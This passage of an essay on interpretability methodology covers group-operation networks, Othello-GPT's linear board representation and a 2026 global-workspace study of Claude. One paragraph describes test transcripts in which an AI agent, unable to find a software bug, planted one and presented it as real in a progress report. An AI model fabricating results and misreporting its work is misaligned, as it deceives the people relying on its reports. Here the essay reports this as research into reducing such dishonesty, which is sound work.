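|---|---|---|---|
| Swap first and third (correct) | CBA | 2 | 3 |
| Do nothing | ABC | 0 | 1 |
| Move all one place right | CAB | 0 | 1 |
| Move all one place left | BCA | 0 | 1 |
| Swap first two | BAC | −1 | 0 |
| Swap last two | ACB | −1 | 0 |

The count is always the trace plus 1, so no measurement of the output scores, on any input, could distinguish a network that calculates this trace from one that counts matches.

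Another piece of evidence was that the tables of input weights seemed to store matrices. They could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, the number needed for a 4 × 4 matrix and a sign. Stander and colleagues found that their networks also used mainly a few representations. They attributed this to the cosets, because numbers that are constant on the cosets of a subgroup can be built from only some of the group's representations. They found no evidence that the weights stored matrices, except for the sign.

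They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, again apart from the sign. Chughtai and colleagues, however, had recovered the matrix ρ(ab) from the neurons' values almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. These results may not conflict. Suppose we write the answers to the nine coset questions in a 3 × 3 grid, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. This grid is a matrix that represents ab, and changing coordinates and dropping a constant part leaves the 2 × 2 matrix for the triangle. So a researcher could recover ρ(ab) from a network that had only checked cosets and never multiplied matrices.

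The remaining evidence came from ablations. Removing the part of the neurons' values that corresponds to the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts the theory treats as noise did no harm. Stander and colleagues did not repeat all these ablations, but they also found that the weights concentrated on a few representations were essential. Both theories imply that damaging these weights will ruin the network's performance.

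### Observations said to tell the theories apart

Stander and colleagues then listed four observations that they thought only the coset theory could explain.

- The numbers each neuron receives are constant on cosets.
- Subgroups and representations do not match up one to one. Neurons for one ten-member subgroup used different representations in different networks, though they behaved identically. The matrix theory would treat them as different circuits.
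- Neurons that check the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that check different cosets of closely related subgroups, the average is −0.2%, even though these neurons often share a representation.
- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns negative sums positive instead of setting them to zero, reduces the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

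The first three observations are consistent with the matrix theory, which doesn't specify how each neuron combines the entries of a matrix. They still support the coset theory more, because the matrix theory would also have allowed other results, as theory B did in the Mercury example.

The fourth observation turned out to be much weaker. It came from interventions that Stander and colleagues designed to test the coset theory. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who replied to Makelov.) Because 53 is prime, the group these networks learn has no subgroups except zero alone and the whole group. The networks therefore can't be using the coset method, which makes them a good null model.

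| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both groups, and the absolute value also reduced the loss in the addition networks, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. These interventions could have refuted the coset theory, but they were not severe tests of it, because a network with no cosets to check also passes them. Wu and colleagues explain the absolute-value result by writing ReLU as the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value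 roughly doubles what remains. The result hardly counts against the matrix multiplication theory either, since Chughtai and colleagues regard this kind of addition as a special case of their algorithm.

Wu and colleagues also found that each neuron in the trained networks draws on just one representation, and never the one that assigns 1 to every permutation. The coset theory fails to explain this, because numbers that are constant on the cosets of a subgroup usually draw on two or more representations, including that one. Each theory therefore described a real pattern that the other did not predict.

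### A structure that produces both patterns

To reconcile the theories, Wu and colleagues examined how each neuron combined the entries of a matrix. For three objects, the structure they describe is the triangle, whose corners are three vectors in the plane. Every matrix in the representation moves each corner onto a corner, and they call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation of S₅ is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Networks that fit their account have at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set, so a full circuit needs at least nine neurons for the triangle and 25 for the five vectors.

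A neuron's weights use one representation because they come from applying that representation's matrices to a vector in the ρ-set. They are constant on cosets because all the permutations that send this vector to the same vector give the same weight. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's table of weights has both properties if and only if it comes from a ρ-set in this way.

Their account also explains how the neurons work together, which the earlier accounts had left vague. Let the triangle's corners have heights of 1, 0 and −1 along some direction. Each candidate c differs from the right answer by some reordering, and applying that reordering to the triangle makes some corners climb and others descend. In this case, their formula for the score reduces to

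score of c = 2 − 1.5 × (total distance climbed)

The right answer moves nothing and scores 2. The other candidates, in the order of the table, score 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1. These scores are neither traces nor counts of matching places, since both methods give the same score to doing nothing and to moving everything one place left. Yet the traces account for 80% of the variation in the scores. A network can therefore produce scores that closely resemble traces without calculating a trace, so the 84.8% reported in 2023 is much weaker evidence for the matrix theory than it seemed.

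### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested all this with compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced. A four-step program takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the best wrong one. Under this explanation, the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so a single pair is enough.
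3. For each pair, calculate the most that the real network's margin could fall short of the idealised one.
4. Count the pairs for which this possible shortfall is smaller than the margin.

The idealised network for three objects has a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the real network could fall short by at most 1 on some pair, it must get that pair right. If it could fall short by 2, the program gives no guarantee, though the network may still be right.

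A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. It usually produces an idealised network unlike the real one, so the possible shortfall is large and the guaranteed accuracy drops towards zero. Wu and colleagues could try several versions of the explanation for each network and keep the one with the highest guarantee, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts were made. Doing the same when estimating an effect, such as by picking the best of 144 attention heads, would be double dipping.

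Running all 14,400 pairs takes 2.2 seconds and shows exactly how accurate these networks are, without a proof. The proofs take 0.75 seconds because the explanation lets the program skip most of the work. Wu and colleagues treat this saving, together with the size of the guarantee, as a measure of how much the explanation captures.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and all of them were about 100% accurate. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For most of the rest the guarantee was zero, and the average across all 100 was 50.4%. Many of the failed networks departed from the explanation, usually because neurons that should have shared a direction did not, or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Excluding networks with these departures left 55, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. That average overstates how well the explanation works, since the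 excluded networks are ones it does not describe. Their own summary is fairer: they understood about half of their networks.

A proof based on the coset theory guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. The theory specifies that a neuron's two input numbers should cancel in certain cases, but not how large their sum should be in others, so the program had to assume the worst case for everything the theory left unspecified. The matrix theory does not specify how ReLU multiplies matrices, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

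A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because the guarantee also depends on how the explanation is translated into a program. Wu and colleagues, who proposed a rival theory, concede that their translation of the coset theory may have been needlessly pessimistic. The coset theory's observations about individual neurons held in every network they examined, including those for which their own proof failed.

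### What the proofs leave open about new networks

A successful proof establishes, with no sampling error, how accurate one set of weights must be across all possible inputs. It also shows that these weights are close to an idealised network that people can understand. It does not rule out other descriptions that fit equally well, so the problem of non-identifiability remains. The proof also does not apply to the next network someone trains, because that network will have different weights.

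Since 45 of the 100 networks had a strong guarantee, the share among many more networks trained in the same way would probably be between 35% and 55%. But the 100 networks differed only in their random starting weights, so the share could be very different for networks with another design or other training pairs. Among networks trained on the 60 even reorderings of five objects, 78% departed from the explanation.

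Some of the best support for the new theory comes from old data. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ and counted how often each representation appeared. They had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but the standard representation was much more common than another one that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so in a network of 128 neurons, a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

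Wu and colleagues knew about this puzzle, but they found the ρ-sets using only the weights of trained networks, so the frequencies are use-novel evidence, like Mercury's orbit. They report that ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as the 2023 frequencies. However, three of those frequencies were about equal, and matrix size alone would also have put the sign near the top and the largest representation at the bottom. The support for the new theory therefore comes from the contrast between the two 4 × 4 representations.

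Work from 2026 derives part of the structure from the training process. Wu and colleagues summarised each neuron's two input tables and its output weights as three small matrices. They found that each matrix had rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and that the output matrix was proportional to the product of the other two. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training leads to the same relation for any finite group. With probability one, each neuron ends up using a single representation or a complex-conjugate pair. Marchetti and colleagues study networks that combine longer sequences of group members. They prove that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

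These theorems apply to networks that nobody has trained yet, but under simplified conditions. He and colleagues assume that neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, that training proceeds in infinitely small steps, and that the training data include every pair. The theorem also does not require the vectors to form a small set that the group rearranges, the property that produces cosets in the 2024 account.

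For groups in which order does not matter, such as addition with remainders, He and colleagues prove that a neuron almost always ends up with the representation that is strongest in its random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a network's starting weights might be used to predict what it will learn. A researcher could now write down the representation each neuron should end up with, train the network, and check.

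## The Othello network: a theory rescued after a failed test

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks store concepts as directions among their activations, so that moving the activations back or forth along a direction weakens or strengthens the concept. If the hypothesis is true, a linear probe should be able to read any concept a network stores. In 2022 a network trained on the board game Othello seemed to be a counterexample. A researcher rescued the hypothesis by redescribing what the network was storing, but almost any theory can be rescued in this way.

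### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Every trapped disc then changes colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at D6, the white disc on D5 lies between D6 and D4 and turns black. White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6.

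In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, with no board, rules or colours, and learned to predict the next square. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without the games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

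The team then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares in every layer. Around 47% of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that recognised empty squares perfectly and guessed colours at random would be wrong on about 23.5%. The linear probes had therefore learned very little about colour. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares in the best layer. On an untrained network, their error rate never fell below 25%, so the probes were not simply working out the board from the moves.

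Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses this information by editing it. In the position after Black's D6, for example, they could adjust the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe's output for D5 changed from black to white. On the altered board, White can no longer play C6, but D3, D7 and F5 become legal. No real game could reach this position, because Black's first move always leaves White with a single disc.

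The researchers tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable positions and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For a new board with five legal moves, for example, they took the network's top five predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edits. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 is therefore about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

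### Why the failed probes mattered

The edits showed that Othello-GPT uses whatever the non-linear probes were reading, and linear probes could not find it. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda considered two explanations. Either the network stored the board in a non-linear form, or it stored simpler features linearly and the non-linear probe combined them into a board. He favoured the second but counted the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first.

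A non-linear representation of the board would have been a setback for interpretability research in general. The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can split any linear reading of it into one contribution per component and trace each contribution to its source. They can't split non-linear readings this way.

Researchers disagreed before anyone knew the answer. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had gone on record predicting that the probe was doing its own computation on top of linear features. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 study, thought the representation was truly non-linear.

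### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda noticed that some neurons fired on every other move. One of them seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when one player was to move, and to the opposite colours when the other player was. This suggested that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white.

Suppose that White answers Black's D6 with C6, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it white again. Three of the squares then change as follows:

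| Square | After Black's D6, White to move | After White's C6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | Black, theirs | Black, mine |
| D5 | Black, theirs | White, theirs |
| E4 | White, mine | White, theirs |

The disc on D4 stays black but goes from "theirs" to "mine". The disc on D5 changes colour but remains "theirs".

To see what this does to a linear probe, suppose that the network stores a number m for each disc, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and a number t, which is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black whenever m and t are equal. A linear probe for colour calculates

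score = am + bt + c

and answers "black" if the score is positive and "white" if it is negative. The two ways for a disc to be black give scores of a + b + c and −a − b + c. These add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two ways for it to be white give a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements. A non-linear probe can do so easily, because |m + t| is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Nanda speculates that the non-linear probes of 2022 had learned something like this.

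In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with the new labels on the same network, without changing its weights. In the best layer, the probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. With the old labels, linear probes reached 75% and non-linear ones 98.7%.

### Was the relabelling ad hoc?

The better fit is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because the hypothesis does not specify which concepts a network stores. A defender can keep trying new concepts until a linear probe works, just as a flexible enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with an example. If a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects, one could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation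 of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation. They accept that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

In this case, though, there was little freedom in choosing the labels. If a label together with the player's turn must determine a disc's colour, only two labellings are possible, apart from swapping the names: the colour itself, or "mine" and "theirs". Picking the better of two options can't explain a jump from 75% to 99.6%. More complicated properties of the board would have offered many more options, but Nanda got his labels from the neurons, not by trying out probes.

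There was also a reason, unrelated to the probes, to expect these labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and if every disc on the board changed colour, White's legal moves would become Black's. A network that stores ownership can therefore use the same calculation on every turn. This reason would have been available in 2022, although Nanda presents it as hindsight.

Asaph Hall's adjusted law of gravity also fitted the orbit it was designed for, but it failed when astronomers applied it to the Moon. The corresponding test for the relabelled board was whether researchers could use the new directions to control the network's moves. They had not used the network's predicted moves to train the probes.

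### Changing the moves with one vector

To turn the disc on D5 from "theirs" to "mine", the researchers took the probe's direction v for that change and added a multiple of it to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the original activation and α sets the size of the change. If the network stores ownership linearly, the same v should work whatever else is on the board. If the representation is non-linear, the change needed will usually depend on the other activations, so a fixed v should often fail.

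Nanda first tried this on a few positions. The first edit worked, but some later ones needed a different α or layer, and he called this the weakest part of his investigation. The 2023 paper reports a larger test on 1,000 cases, scored the same way as in 2022. Adding the vector left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older step-by-step method and 2.72 with no edit. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also recreated the linear probes and reports nearly perfect edits.

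The test was less risky because the 2022 study had already shown that editing this network's internal board changes its moves. The new prediction was that a single fixed direction per square would be enough. The researchers could also adjust α and choose which layers to edit, and they found that the edit had to cover enough layers. But neither choice contains information about which moves are legal in 1,000 different positions.

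A normally idle pathway, like the one Makelov's team found in GPT-2, could explain the effect of a patch that only switches the model's output between two names. It is a much less plausible explanation for the Othello result, since the pathway would have to apply the rules of Othello to the edited board.

Nanda and colleagues found other signs that the network distinguishes between the players in this way. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's moves. The researchers also found directions for discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting such a direction, as though the flip had not happened, gave an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

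The 2023 paper concludes that the linear representation hypothesis has "real predictive power". In his own account, Nanda calls the result moderate evidence that models in general use linear representations, and warns that Othello is far simpler than language. His caution seems right. Olah correctly predicted that some linear features would turn up, but if "mine" and "theirs" had failed, a believer could have gone on looking for others. The specific claim about ownership deserves most of the credit, because it could much more easily have been proved wrong when the researchers edited the board.

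### A retest with new games and a better baseline

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the linear probes as resolving the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. But a linear probe can still be fairly accurate when the network has no internal board, if the moves themselves reveal much of the board's state. The 2023 paper compared its probes with ones trained on an untrained network, but those were a poor null model because they scored only about 35%, worse than answering "empty" every time.

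*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) retested the original network on 1,000 newly generated games against a more demanding baseline. The baseline used the move list to determine which player had placed each disc and how long ago, but it did not account for flips. Any accuracy above the baseline's must therefore come from information about flips.

| Method | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
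|---|---|---|
| Chance | 46% | 46% |
| Moves without flips | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe on the network | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Non-linear probe on the network | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The linear probe for colour did worse than a method that ignores the central rule of the game. With the new labels, the linear probe covered about 92% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the earlier teams, so the network may contain more than these figures show. The result strongly supports the claim that the board can be read linearly. It doesn't test whether the network uses the board, because Garg made no edits.

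All of this evidence comes from one set of weights, so the linear board could be an accident of a single training run. Later work has found linear boards in other networks trained on the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found them in networks of different depths, generally clearer in later layers, and edits showed that the board influenced the predicted move at certain layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports the same even for a network with one layer and one attention head. For a smaller 6 × 6 board, alfredclwong (2025) trained a network whose predictions were legal 99.97% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from that network too.

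*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models and criticised the earlier reliance on probes. It reports up to 99% accuracy with a method that needs no labelled boards. These retests on new models make it very unlikely that the earlier result was an accident, at least for networks trained on Othello.

### A bag of heuristics

A network could store an accurate board without having learned the rules of Othello in any general form. Nanda and colleagues found an early sign of this. If the network worked out the board first and then the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the complete list of moves. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the list of moves was often complete first. Editing the stored board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network was still using it, but it also seemed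 to have a quicker method. It might, for instance, rely on the fact that when few empty squares remain, most of them are likely to be legal moves.

In 2024 researchers examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT to find out how it computes the board. They used the linear probes, so they did not dispute that the board could be read linearly. One neuron in the second layer follows a rule about a single line of squares. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is often right, because the player who has just moved is now the opponent and may have flipped those discs. But the neuron also fires in positions where the rule gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct. The neuron does not apply the rule to other lines on the board.

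The group found something similar in how the network chooses moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For 75% of them, a neuron in one of three layers detected almost perfectly whether the pattern, or another permitting the same move, was on the board. Disabling such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by only 1.5% on average, which suggests that many neurons contribute to predicting each move. The group's best guess was that the network had learned a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

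It is hard to know what a compact algorithm would look like in a transformer. A person would update the board after every move, but a network with eight layers can't make 60 updates in sequence, so it has to check many squares at once. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs as a long series of local checks, so finding many local checks in the network is weak evidence against a general rule. The network's rules that misfire and need correcting are better evidence, because a program that applied the rules of Othello exactly would not contain them.

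### What a world model requires

People often describe Othello-GPT as having a world model, which can mean anything from a board state that can be read from the network's activations to an understanding of the game. *Case Studies*, an online collection that grades published interpretability claims, rates the evidence as "causally suggestive" and objects that "world model" implies more than "linearly decodable".

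In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition that does not depend on probes. They treat a game as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Under their definition, a network recovers the game if, after any sequence of legal moves, it allows exactly the continuations the game allows.

By this definition, a very low rate of illegal moves is weaker evidence than it might seem. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the game and gives each column the same probability will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It has no information about the board, but it makes mistakes only once a column is full. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways.

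The compression test uses different sequences that lead to the same position. In Othello, the openings C5, E6, F3, E3, F4 and C5, E6, F4, E3, F3 produce the same board with White to move. If a network allows some continuation after one of them but not after the other, it has treated one position as two. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are legal in one position but not in the other.

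Vafa and colleagues first applied these tests to transformers trained on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time, and probes suggested that they kept track of the taxi's location. But the street map implied by their outputs contained impossible streets and flyovers, and their routes failed when the researchers added detours.

On Othello, the network trained on random games did well. A second network from the 2022 study, trained on only about 140,000 games between expert players, did badly and broke down when the researchers made it play moves other than its top predictions. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Yet non-linear probes had read more than 90% of its squares correctly, so its activations contained most of the board even though it did not play a consistent game.

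These tests measure only outputs, so they can't show whether either network stores its board linearly. They do support the separate claim that the network trained on random games keeps track of the game's states. There is good evidence that this network has a world model, if that means tracking the states and using them to choose moves. But some definitions also require the network to have learned the rules in a form that applies anywhere on the board, and the neurons examined in 2024 are evidence against that.

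Nanda thought the original study had already shown that a network trained only to predict the next move can form a world model, and he did not see his own work as mainly about that question. He was less sure that language models often do the same. He roughly estimated that Othello-GPT uses 128 of its 512 dimensions to represent the board. That is worthwhile for a network whose only task is to find legal moves, but a language model that encounters only an occasional game might use shortcuts that need less capacity.

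## The workspace claim of 2026: predictions taken from brain science

Nanda got the labels "mine" and "theirs" by looking inside Othello-GPT, then tested them on the same network. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a claim whose predictions came instead from global workspace theory, an account of the human brain that predates large language models.

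The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988. It holds that the brain consists largely of specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A shared workspace takes in a small amount of information at a time and broadcasts it to all the processors. People can report this information and reason with it, but they are unaware of the rest of the brain's work. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed which neurons might form the workspace and what their activity should look like.

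Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that Claude has developed something similar to the global workspace described in brain science. They found a small set of representations that the model can readily put into words, and report that it also uses them in reasoning. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the structural claim does not depend on the answer.

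Nobody designed global workspace theory to fit language models, so any success it has with them can't be due to overfitting. But researchers have to decide what counts as a workspace or a broadcast in a transformer, and they can do so after seeing the results.

### Reading the words a model is ready to use

The team's main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

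1. Choose a layer and a position in a text. Calculate how a tiny change in each number of the residual stream there would change each number in the final layer, at the same position and at every later one. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer.
3. Multiply an activation from any new text by its layer's matrix. This estimates what the activation would contribute to the final layer in an average context.
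4. Apply the model's own last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every token, and rank the tokens.

In symbols, the matrix for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The readout is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

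The averaging matters most. If moving an activation along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 4 in one text and by 2 in another, the average is 3, so the lens links this direction to "spider". Moving the activation along another direction might raise the score by 6 in one text and lower it by 6 in another. The average is then zero, so the lens does not link that direction to "spider".

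Each token has its own direction in each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combining enough of these vectors could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation made of three parts "spider" and one part "web" would be in the J-space, but one that needs 200 vectors would not. They split each activation by finding the nearest point in the J-space and counting the remainder as outside it. The J-space part never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation in activations.

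The researchers call the limit on the number of vectors somewhat arbitrary and vary it between experiments. They can also edit an activation, for example to swap "spider" for "ant". They measure how much of each word's vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged.

### Five properties, one of them built in

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, lists five properties of the J-space:

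- Report: Claude can name what the J-space contains when someone asks.
- Control: Claude can bring a concept into the J-space when told to.
- Reasoning: the J-space holds the unspoken steps of a problem, and changing them changes the answer.
- Flexible use: many different tasks can draw on the same representation.
- Selectivity: routine processing mostly does without the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues used the first property to find the J-space. The J-lens selects directions that make the model produce certain words, so we should expect these directions to affect what the model reports. In one experiment, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the "Rugby" vector into its activations, it answered "Rugby".

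They also built concept vectors without the lens, using the model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and made the swap with each part separately. The inside part held only 6 to 7% of the variation, but it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part. The lens made this result likely but did not guarantee it, because the outside part could have worked just as well.

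To test control, the team told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in the J-lens readout partway through the copied text. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones. A concept appeared most often when Claude was told to think about it, less often when Claude was told to ignore it, and least often when there was no instruction.

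To test reasoning, the team used questions with an unspoken middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Flexible use requires the same edit to work for many questions. When "China" replaced "France", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. On a wider set that also covered months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Swaps of number words did particularly badly, possibly because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or does not represent them along the directions for their tokens.

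The most interesting results concern selectivity. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often for all these tasks.

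### Were the other four results predictions?

Calculating the J-lens requires only the model's weights and 1,000 unrelated texts, not knowledge of how Claude answers questions about spiders. So by Worrall's test, the results for the other four properties are use-novel. Whether they are also novel predictions depends on what rival theories would lead us to expect.

One rival explanation is that J-lens vectors merely push the model towards saying particular words. That can explain why adding the "French" vector makes the model say "French", but not why the same vector turns "Hola" into "Bonjour".

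A stronger rival explanation is that Claude has a working memory with no special resemblance to the brain's workspace. Nanda defends this idea in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited. A network that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down has to store the 7 somewhere between layers. If many parts of the network produce or use a concept, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. A concept that passes between only two parts need not use the shared direction. This simple theory predicts reasoning, flexible use and selectivity. Nanda suspected that such a memory existed before he read the paper, and he finds the evidence for it overwhelming. He has no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace.

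Control is harder for his theory to explain. It surprised Nanda, who has no good account of how it works. But Gurnee and colleagues also found that merely mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Some of the apparent control may therefore come from the word's presence in the prompt. This can't explain the arithmetic example, where the prompt contained neither "nine" nor "seven".

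The prediction about selectivity is also weak because nobody has an independent definition of routine processing for a language model. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position barely affected multiple-choice exams or judgements of sentiment, but it badly damaged translation, summarising and a general-knowledge quiz, even though the exams and the quiz both require recalling facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining a model's automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space. If so, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition.

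Their boldest prediction was about a model they had not yet trained. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something different when interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. To test this, they took unfinished transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical principles relevant to the task. They trained it only on these replies and never asked it to reflect in the later tests.

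One test used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. Haiku then had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), Haiku's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. When the researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. The same procedure reversed only part of the improvement on a second test, about deceptive instructions.

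This prediction was risky, and it largely succeeded. But Nanda thinks it gives little support to the paper's main claims, because many theories of how language models work could have suggested the same training method. Removing the vectors provides better evidence because it connects the improvement to the J-space.

### The tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed

To favour a global workspace over an ordinary working memory, researchers need predictions that only the workspace theory makes. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's architects, supplied some. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes their exchanges with the Anthropic team in late May and early June 2026, while the paper was still changing. They put their comments on later results in italics, so readers can see what they had asked for before those results came in.

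In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper had not shown ignition. In ignition, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness tends to push a person's brain activity into one of two states, with little in between. They proposed giving Claude stimuli of graded strength to see whether its J-space would switch in the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues did this by mixing the input numbers that represent two countries, in proportions of 1 − α and α. They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and measured where the resulting activation lay on a scale from 0 (the first country unmixed) to 1 (the second). A layer that passed on a 30% blend unchanged would give a value of about 0.3. The early layers behaved roughly like this. From about 38% of the way through the model, the values stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other as α crossed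 a threshold.

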